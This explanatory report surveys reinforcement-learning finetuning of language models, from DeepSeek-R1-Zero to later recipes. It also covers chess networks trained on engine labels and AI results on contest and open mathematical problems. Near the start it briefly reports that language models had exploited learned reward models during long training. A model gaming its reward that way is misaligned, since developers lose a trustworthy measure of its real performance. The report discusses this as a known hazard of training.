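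DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, and prompted it to write its reasoning before its answer, with markers around each part. The reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy score and a format score. The accuracy score required mathematical answers to match the reference answer and programs to pass their tests, and the format score required the reasoning to be inside its markers. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided reward models for these tasks because it had seen language models exploit them during long training.

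Before training, the model solved 15.6% of problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. After 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempts, it solved 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised this to 86.7%. On the hardest level of MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

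The responses became much longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly reviewed its own work and tried other approaches, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was rare until partway through training and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped then, so the higher limit probably accounts for part of the change.

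R1-Zero's final training used no human solutions, but its base model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including worked solutions. Some web pages in that earlier training data also contained answers by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include these deliberately. DeepSeek thinks the earlier training let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

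R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and often mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at general writing. To make R1, DeepSeek combined several of the methods. It first trained the base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another model had rewritten in a conversational style. Then it applied reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model for a round of expert iteration, keeping about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and adding about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. DeepSeek then trained the base model on all of these examples and finished with reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general requests.

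| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| After imitating a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| After imitating about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

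Codeforces is a programming-competition site, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses another model to judge answers to general requests. The base model scored 78.1% on AIME after training only to imitate the 800,000 examples, about the same as R1-Zero. A model can evidently learn much of the skill by copying good solutions once reinforcement learning has found them.

The final R1 did worse than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad, possibly because its more readable style hurt performance. But the two models' training also differed in several other ways, including the maximum response length. The olympiad problems appeared after DeepSeek collected the base model's training data, so the model could not have memorised them.

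R1 was superhuman only by modest standards. It beat the average AIME entrant and 96.3% of human participants on Codeforces, but people with doctorates and web access did better on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. R1 also gained little in software engineering. It solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same base. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on these tasks because grading them took so long.

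Training R1-Zero took 101,000 processor-hours, roughly 4% of what DeepSeek-V3 had needed. At a rental price of $2 per hour, that comes to about $202,000.

### How the recipe has changed

Developers now do much more to prepare a model before reinforcement learning starts. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and its developers did not deliberately include synthetic data. Many developers add a stage called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a specialised collection of text. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of 1.15 trillion tokens, most of them reasoning text. This included a large amount of synthetic reasoning that the developers designed with later reinforcement learning in mind.

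Mid-training helps because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every attempt in a group fails. Mid-training can raise a model's success rate on a task from practically zero to a few percent, which gives GRPO some successes to work with. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning helped most with tasks near the edge of what the model could already do, and in which using part of a fixed budget for mid-training improved the final result. The paper suggests choosing mid-training data for the skills that reinforcement learning will need, even if other data would give a higher score before reinforcement learning starts.

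Variety in the data also seems to matter. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), researchers had a model solve the same problems using different approaches, then trained it on those solutions. With 16 approaches, 23.3% of the model's solutions combined more than one approach before reinforcement learning and 56.7% did afterwards, although the mid-training examples had not explicitly shown such combinations. Another model identified the approaches, so the exact percentages depend on how it classified them.

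Direct reinforcement learning from a base model, as in R1-Zero, can still work, but a short period of imitation first often works better. *TRACE* (2026) tested this on a diagnostic task in which an agent has to identify causes. A 35-billion-weight model solved 15.9% of cases before training, 43.4% after reinforcement learning alone, 63.7% after imitation alone, and 75.7% after imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 5, with no training on the task, solved 68.6%. Part of the problem with skipping imitation was that the grader could read only 68% of the resulting model's decisions, compared with all of them when training began with imitation.

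GRPO itself has changed less. *DAPO* (2025) introduced several widely used modifications, including a requirement that every group contain both correct and incorrect attempts. The software keeps sampling until it has enough such groups, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that this takes extra computation. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, it must generate about 13 groups of eight attempts to get one useful group.

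DAPO also sets separate upper and lower clipping limits. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping takes effect, which makes it hard for the model to learn unusual but successful ideas. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a common setting of 0.28 for increases and 0.2 for decreases. Unlike GRPO, DAPO weights all tokens in the group equally. GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would in one of 1,000 tokens.

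DAPO drops the KL penalty, and later work such as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does the same to encourage exploration. Staying close to the base model matters less with an exact verifier than with a reward model that makes mistakes.

Plain GRPO is still a common baseline. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a new variant beat it by an average of 6 percentage points across five mathematics benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.6 points). That is useful, but far smaller than R1-Zero's gain over its base model.

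Developers have also become better at predicting what more training will achieve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as computation increases:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the level where it flattens out, C is the computation used so far, and B controls how steep the curve is. When C equals C_mid, the model has made half of its eventual gain. A curve fitted to the early part of a 100,000-hour run closely predicted the rest.

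*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found these forecasts highly reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computation used to fit the curve, but less reliable in coding and planning, where training is noisier. Most runs also end well before the curve flattens, which makes A difficult to estimate.

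## How far does cheap synthetic data carry a model at chess?

Cotton-Barratt predicted that training on engine-made data would make a chess model better than the best humans playing by intuition, though perhaps not better than programs that search. This is close to what has happened: networks that don't search now play fast games at grandmaster level but still lose heavily to engines. Most of these networks use the same transformer design as language models but were trained only on chess, with no pretraining on general text. They show how much synthetic data can teach, but they are weaker evidence about finetuning a general language model.

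### Fifteen billion labelled moves

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran the largest public experiment of this kind. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish 16, the strongest engine of the time, then evaluated each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion move values, which would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days to compute. The human games supplied only the positions, so the players' skill didn't limit the quality of the labels.

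Stockfish searches through possible continuations and scores a move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted each score into an estimated chance of winning:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn comes to 59%, and an advantage of three pawns to 75%.

They trained transformers with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million weights to predict these percentages. Each model takes a position and one legal move and outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges between 0% and 100%. The average of that distribution is the move's predicted value. For example, if a model gives a 70% probability to a value near 60% and a 30% probability to a value near 40%, the predicted value is about 54%. Software runs one forward pass for each legal move, usually about 30 per turn, and plays the move with the highest predicted value. The model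 never explores the opponent's replies.

The software needed some help to finish won games. When many moves have values near 100%, the model may switch between winning plans and never deliver checkmate. If the model's top five moves all scored above 99%, and Stockfish also scored them above 99%, the software played Stockfish's choice among them.

Memorisation can't explain much of the models' skill. About 15% of the ordinary test positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from early in the game, but only 1.3% of the puzzle positions did. The largest model still found the whole solution to 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles.

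Larger models were stronger if they had enough data. With 10,000 games, models of 7 million weights or more began to overfit, improving on the training positions but getting worse on new ones. The overfitting stopped at 100,000 games, and accuracy improved further with a million.

The choice of label mattered a great deal. Ruoss and colleagues trained three small models on the same million games. The first predicted the value of every move, the second predicted the value of each position, and the third copied Stockfish's best move. In a tournament among the three, the move-value model finished 235 rating points ahead of the position-value model and 492 ahead of the copying model. Most of its lead over the position-value model came from having about 30 times as many labels. When all three had the same number of labels, the two value models were about equal, but the copying model, whose labels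 contained no information about how good the other moves were, was still some 250 points behind.

Better labels made little difference to a small model. Its puzzle accuracy stayed at about 83–84% when Stockfish had half a second per move instead of 50 milliseconds. Removing duplicate positions mattered far more. When the researchers sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, so that common openings dominated, accuracy fell to 50%.

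### What the ratings mean

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only the difference matters, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any expected score. A rating therefore measures a player's strength relative to a particular pool of players, and ratings from different pools may not be comparable.

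| Opponents | Largest ChessBench model | Stockfish as used for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| People, in Lichess blitz | 2895 | – |
| Mostly bots, in Lichess blitz | 2299 | 2713 |
| Other programs, in the researchers' tournament | 2299 | 2711 |

The model's two ratings of 2299 are one measurement, because the researchers used its Lichess result against bots to fix the tournament scale. Its rating against people is almost 600 points higher than its rating against bots, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. People resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the model a chance to throw away a won game. People and bots also seldom play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. The model also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots are better at punishing. Strong players who reviewed its games found that in most of its losses to bots, it lost because of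 a single tactical blunder.

The researchers call the model's rating of 2895 grandmaster level, but a grandmaster can be much weaker than the best human player. The international chess federation, FIDE, requires a rating of 2500 for the grandmaster title, while Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882. Under the Elo formula, a 2500 player would score about 10% against Carlsen at that peak. The model's 2895 can't be compared directly with Carlsen's 2882, because Lichess and FIDE ratings come from different pools of players.

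Cotton-Barratt's baseline, intuitive play, was also narrower than overall strength, and no rating measures it. Blitz ratings come closest because players have only a few minutes for the whole game, though they still calculate when they can. A model that plays blitz as well as a grandmaster probably plays better than that grandmaster would on intuition alone. The same may be true for the very best players, but 174 games against whoever accepted a challenge on Lichess aren't enough to show that.

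### How much search still adds

A 412-point gap means the largest model would score about 9% against the engine that labelled its data. The model falls short partly because, in sharp positions, a network can judge most moves accurately and still miss the one reply that refutes its choice. A search program will usually find that reply.

Comparing the same network with and without search gives a cleaner measure. Ruoss and colleagues did this for AlphaZero and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Each program's network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates who is winning. Without search, the program can play the most probable move under the policy, or it can try every legal move and choose the one that leads to the best value.

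| Program | Policy only | Value only | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds at least 440 points in each case. When the Leela network uses its value output, it is also stronger without search than the largest ChessBench model, so a program that doesn't look ahead can exceed 2299.

Better design raises that limit further. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a Leela transformer with 243 million weights on 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself using search. In 1,000 games against the largest ChessBench model, the new model was rated 2347 on the ChessBench scale when it played the move its policy gave the highest probability. This takes one forward pass per turn and about a thirtieth of the ChessBench model's computation.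 Using the value output instead raised the rating to 2385. Much of the improvement came from a better way of representing how squares relate to each other, since a distant square on a bishop's diagonal can matter more to the bishop than an adjacent square. Leela's developers also did not need a stronger program to label positions, because search improved the training games, as it had for AlphaGo Zero.

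A network's judgement can be more accurate than a long search. In one computer championship game, Leela set up a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as a seven-pawn advantage for its own side. Monroe and Chalmers's network put the probability of a draw at 76%, and the game was drawn.

The opposite kind of error appears in BT4, a later Leela transformer. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes it as a 15-layer model that solves 93.5% of the ChessBench puzzles. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke BT4's computation into simpler components, many of which correspond to chess ideas such as "an enemy rook defends this square". They then altered individual components to see how the move probabilities changed.

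In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 29%, and gave 36% to a pawn capture that doesn't end the game. The network did represent the relevant facts, since altering it so that the pawn appeared to be defended by a rook lowered the queen move's probability to 9%. The original 29% was low partly because of one of White's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing that pawn from the board raised the probability to 92%. A program that tried each legal move would have found the checkmate at once.

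Lin and colleagues also found that BT4 evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. The components that most influenced each of its two top-rated moves in a position overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when it rated one much higher than the other. Some components track what might happen a few moves later, so the network looks ahead to a limited extent. But it must do all this within 15 layers, however difficult the position is.

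Search and a trained network work well together. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.7 billion weights on text describing board games. It uses the architecture of Google's Gemini models but started from random weights and cannot hold a conversation. Given a position, it lists the legal moves and their values, and it can also work out the position after each move.

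In external search, a separate program repeatedly follows promising lines of play, has the model evaluate a new position at the end of each, and uses the results to revise its estimates of the earlier moves. The model was rated 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000. Stockfish at its highest setting was rated 3474. The largest ChessBench model scored 2926 on this scale, which again shows that a rating means little without knowing the pool of players behind it. Schultz and colleagues based their scale on published blitz ratings for Stockfish, but their model with search was too slow to play at blitz speed.

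Finetuning on written-out search trees taught the model to search internally, exploring several lines in its own text before choosing a move. It played better when it wrote longer searches. This is the chess equivalent of a chain of thought, and the model learned it from synthetic data and needed no outside program to manage the search.

### Unfamiliar positions

Synthetic data teaches a model most about positions like the ones it contains. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest model on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Its rating against bots fell from 2054 to 1539. Schultz and colleagues included Chess960 games in their model's training data, and their model beat the largest ChessBench model at Chess960, though the two were equal at ordinary chess.

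Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that the rules a model had learned carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than its strategy did. They trained a 270-million-weight model to copy Stockfish's best moves, after removing positions that can only arise when a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens. The model's moves were legal in 97% of positions with extra pieces, and in 90% of artificial positions with up to 15 white knights. But it chose Stockfish's best move in only 2% of the artificial positions, compared with 56% of ordinary ones.

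This model came third at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960 in a tournament against five weak settings of Stockfish. Its ratings against opponents on Lichess were about the same in both games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, so Chess960's shuffled starting position hurts both sides, whereas Stockfish calculates the same way from any position.

In bullet chess, which is faster than blitz, the model was rated only about 1550, roughly average for Lichess. It had as many weights as the largest ChessBench model and was trained on nearly the same positions. The comparison is rough because the games were played at different speeds, but the result fits the earlier finding that best-move labels discard most of the information in the engine's analysis.

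### General language models

The transformer design used for text can also support strong chess play. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimates a rating of 2630 for a chess-trained model built on Meta's Llama, compared with 2682 for the ChessBench model. But public attempts to finetune small general models on chess have mostly produced much weaker players.

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) reviews three language models trained on chess. ChessGPT, with 3 billion weights, was trained on a large collection of games, puzzles and chess websites. ChessLLM, of similar size, was trained on engine-labelled positions and reached a rating of about 1530 against weak settings of Stockfish, with up to ten tries at each move. C1-4B comes closest to the full method of finetuning on a success metric. Its developers first trained a 4-billion-weight model on puzzles, then used reinforcement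 learning to reward it for finding Stockfish's best move. It got the first move right in 48% of puzzles.

Tang trained a model with just 25 million weights on only 13.4 million labelled positions. On puzzles that require checkmate in one to three moves, it found a correct move in 85% of positions, compared with 28% for the better version of ChessGPT. It also beat C1-4B on a similar but not identical set of puzzles. Tang concludes that pattern-matching explains most of what these models can do. The small model had a big advantage because nearly all its training positions came from the same puzzle database as the test. When Tang trained another copy on about 55,000 positions from engine games, it found only 2% of the moves. Still, the result shows that a general model's knowledge of language does not make up for having too little chess data of the right kind.

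The leading general models play better than these small ones, without any finetuning by the people who test them. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's o3 did better than the average Chess.com player, who is rated 611. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models from early 2026 each played 40 games against every other model, without tools or a list of legal moves. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first. The models were about equal in the opening, and the stronger ones pulled ahead in the middle of the game. The weaker ones attempted more illegal moves as the game went on.

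By November 2026, the public leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among language models at 2243, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. The leaderboard converts the top rating to about 2130 on the FIDE scale, the level of a strong club player. A player at that level is far stronger than most people who play chess but would score only about 11% against someone rated 2500. The exact order is uncertain because Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games at that setting, and its true rating could plausibly be between about 2040 and 2450.

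These models also get much of their strength from calculating in text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash is rated 1866 when it can reason at medium length before each move, but 328 at its minimal reasoning setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drops from 1072 to 645 without reasoning. So the general models are weakest at the intuitive play that Cotton-Barratt's prediction was about, and newer ones are not clearly improving at it. The highest-rated model on the leaderboard that doesn't reason first, at 1643, is still GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023.

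## What have exact checkers achieved in mathematics and programming?

General language models still lose to strong chess players, but they have surpassed the best mathematicians on some problems. In 2025 they won medals in student contests, and by the end of 2026 they had proved theorems that mathematicians had wanted for decades. In programming, AI systems have beaten the best human entries in some contests for fast or high-scoring code. Exact checkers let developers train models for such tasks and recognise success. But the largest results also took enormous amounts of computation and some human guidance, so it is hard to say how much finetuning contributed.

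### From contests to research problems

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language, reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026), it trained for each test problem separately, using reinforcement learning on easier versions of the problem written by a language model. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary prose. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the main programming contest for universities, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best student team solved 11.

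FrontierMath Tier 4 is much harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes it as 43 exceptionally difficult problems within a larger benchmark, where a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 31% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, up from a previous best of 19%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), it has also solved the one remaining problem in the set that no model had solved.

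Corrections to the benchmark may account for part of the rise. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and a model can't get credit for a right answer if the stored answer is wrong. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, but this doesn't seem to have helped its model. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't have.

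Somebody already knew the answer to each of these problems. A near-perfect score is probably better than any individual mathematician could achieve, because few people could attempt questions in so many fields, but a model could in principle reach it by combining what specialists have written. Open problems are a better test of whether models can go beyond the people who wrote their training data, because there is no solution to imitate.

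### Theorems that nobody had proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is then acted on by a smooth outside force. This settles one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, six of which had still been open, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

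OpenAI also found a faster way to multiply large matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n grids, and decades of work had reduced this to about n^2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25. For very large grids, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 with this method, compared with 8 for the school method. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) is an outside account of the method with an explicit algorithm. In November OpenAI released what it presents as a proof that no method can do better, and a computer has checked part of it. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof, if it holds, refutes a long-standing conjecture that multiplying matrices takes hardly longer than writing them down.

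The Riemann hypothesis is the 1859 conjecture that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to a comment in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

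Alpöge published no conventional paper. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a formal language for proofs, and nobody could read all of it in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched the statement in Mathlib, which rules out a correct proof of some easier claim. Several checkers in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

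The proof checker is about as exact as a success metric gets, but it measures only correctness, so a shorter or clearer proof would score no higher. Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument greatly, and mathematicians still have to work out its new ideas.

### How much of this is due to finetuning?

According to OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes run, the company began training a new model on August 28. It considers this model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI staff set the model to work on all the open ones. Many copies of the model ran as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down.

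About 100 agents first solved an easier problem, proving in roughly 50 hours that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 had a proof for Navier–Stokes. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it.

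The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens. That is about 13 million for each of 10,000 agents, and 13 million tokens is roughly the length of a hundred books. The total would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, as given in Li's report on that model's launch (2026). The new model's cost may be quite different, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a consistent figure from OpenAI's executives, who put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

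People had also done relevant work before the proof. Scientific American describes an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took it up about a year before the proof, using Anthropic's models, and on August 15 they proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of this work before its release. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it thinks this unlikely.

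With a much smaller budget, GPT-6 Astra solved only two (3%) of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave it and four other AI systems $300 for each problem. Bloom had selected the problems for interest and difficulty from a list of 652, and an answer counted only if it was a proof or disproof in Lean. At GPT-6 Astra's list price, $300 buys at most 6 million output tokens, less than a 20,000th of what the Navier–Stokes proof used. The models and problems differ, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of scale, but the result suggests that training alone doesn't yet make open problems routine.

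The Riemann proof involved less publicly known machinery and more human direction. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes steering the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem, where two ideas could combine. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As an example, Alpöge cites Claude's suggestion for the length of a chain of transformations, a key choice that number theorists would find startling. Anthropic had earlier described an attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but found a new result about the zeta function. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports that the successful attempt used a model Anthropic had not yet released. This attempt may have succeeded because of the better model, better guidance or the extra weeks of work.

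The companies have published little that would settle the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits research in "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", without specifying how much each contributed. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't describe how the company trained the model, or whether the further training during the run used anything the agents had found. It also doesn't include a comparison run with an older model and the same agents. Kahn reports that METR, an outside evaluator, could not publish Anthropic's own assessment of how much progress came from fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs rather than better training methods.

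Separating the effect of weight updates from other causes requires running the same model with and without them. In one such comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored much higher than its base model, and the updates clearly caused most of the gain. The most informative public experiments on surpassing the best humans use problems with a numerical score, where any improvement on the record counts.

### Searching with frozen weights

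Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves on records without changing the language model's weights. It keeps a store of earlier programs and their scores, puts some of them into a prompt, and asks the model for a better version. It then scores the result and adds it to the store, so the prompts improve as the store does. The rules for choosing programs use ideas from evolution, such as combining two good programs or preserving variety.

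One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a problem that Erdős posed in 1955 about splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size. Subtracting every number in the second set from every number in the first gives a list of differences, and the goal is to make the most common difference appear as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four distinct differences, so the minimum is 1. For large n the minimum is about 0.38n, and mathematicians had shown that the coefficient of n lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound to 0.380924.

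The model writes a program that constructs a step function, a graph made of flat pieces, which describes how to divide the numbers. A known theorem turns any valid function of this kind into an upper limit on the constant, and a short calculation gives the value, so the model doesn't have to write a proof. This suits search very well because a slightly better function gets a slightly better score.

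### Training on a single problem

Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept the store of earlier solutions but also trained the model while it worked. Their method, TTT-Discover (TTT stands for test-time training), applies reinforcement learning to a single problem. It aims to find one solution better than the best known, and the trained model has no use after that.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, which is the wrong target here. Suppose the record is 1.5. One approach always scores 1, and another scores 2 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, but only the second can break the record. TTT-Discover therefore raises a different quantity:

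log(average of exp(β × score))

The exponential gives high scores extra weight, as in the formula for π*, but here β multiplies the score instead of dividing it. In the example, the riskier approach does better once β is above about 2.2. As β grows, the best score matters more relative to the average.

No single β worked well throughout training, because a high value made early training unstable and a low value gave the model almost nothing to learn from later, when improvements were tiny. The researchers therefore adjusted β automatically for each starting solution by limiting how far one update could move the model's probabilities.

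The software also has to decide which earlier solution each group of attempts should start from. It gives every stored solution s a priority:

Q(s) + c × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best score that any attempt starting from s has reached, and P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store. n(s) is the number of times the software has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of times it has built on any solution, and c sets how much it explores. A solution that has led to no improvement after many attempts loses priority to one that the software has hardly tried. Game-playing programs use similar rules, but they use the average result from a position, while TTT-Discover uses the best.

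The experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI had already finetuned for reasoning. Each run had 50 training steps with 512 attempts per step, for a total of 25,600 attempts. Training adjusted a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. A run cost about $500, or two cents per attempt. As a baseline, the researchers took the best of 25,600 separate attempts by the same model, without training it or reusing earlier attempts.

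| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Untrained, best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap constant (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation constant (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation constant (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| GPU code on Nvidia's H100, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
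| Fishing-net contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Scheduling contest, millions (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Noise removal in cell data (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The autocorrelation problems also ask for a step function that proves a tight limit on a constant. TTT-Discover beat the best human result in every row of the table and the best earlier AI result in all but one. The exception is the second autocorrelation problem, where a later version of AlphaEvolve remains ahead with a function of 50,000 pieces. The researchers also tried packing circles into a square but only matched the best known arrangements.

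Some of the wins are small. The new Erdős limit closes about 3% of the gap between the limits that mathematicians had proved. In the fishing-net contest, held by the Japanese site AtCoder, entrants wrote programs to draw a net around as many target points as possible. TTT-Discover scored about 0.01% higher than the winner, and it started from an earlier AI system's program that would have come fifth. In the scheduling contest, TTT-Discover started from scratch. The earlier AI result in the table for that contest, by Sakana AI's ALE-Agent, was the first win by an AI in this contest series.

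In the cell-data task, the model wrote programs to remove measurement noise from records of which genes individual cells are using. The programs were scored on one dataset during training, and the final program beat the standard method on two others, so it had not just fitted the first. But Eric Sun, a computational biologist who reviewed it, warned that better scores on such benchmarks don't always lead to new biological insights.

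The column for untrained attempts helps separate the effect of finetuning from other causes. On the Erdős problem and the second autocorrelation problem, gpt-oss-120b beat the best human result without any training on the problem. Much of the success on these two problems therefore came from a capable model, an exact score and many attempts. In the other five rows, the untrained model did worse than the best human.

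The strength of the starting model also matters. With Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, TTT-Discover reached 0.380932 on the Erdős problem, just short of the human record. With the same model, it beat the original AlphaEvolve on both autocorrelation problems, although AlphaEvolve used Google's much stronger Gemini models. It also beat ThetaEvolve, another method that updates a small model's weights during the search.

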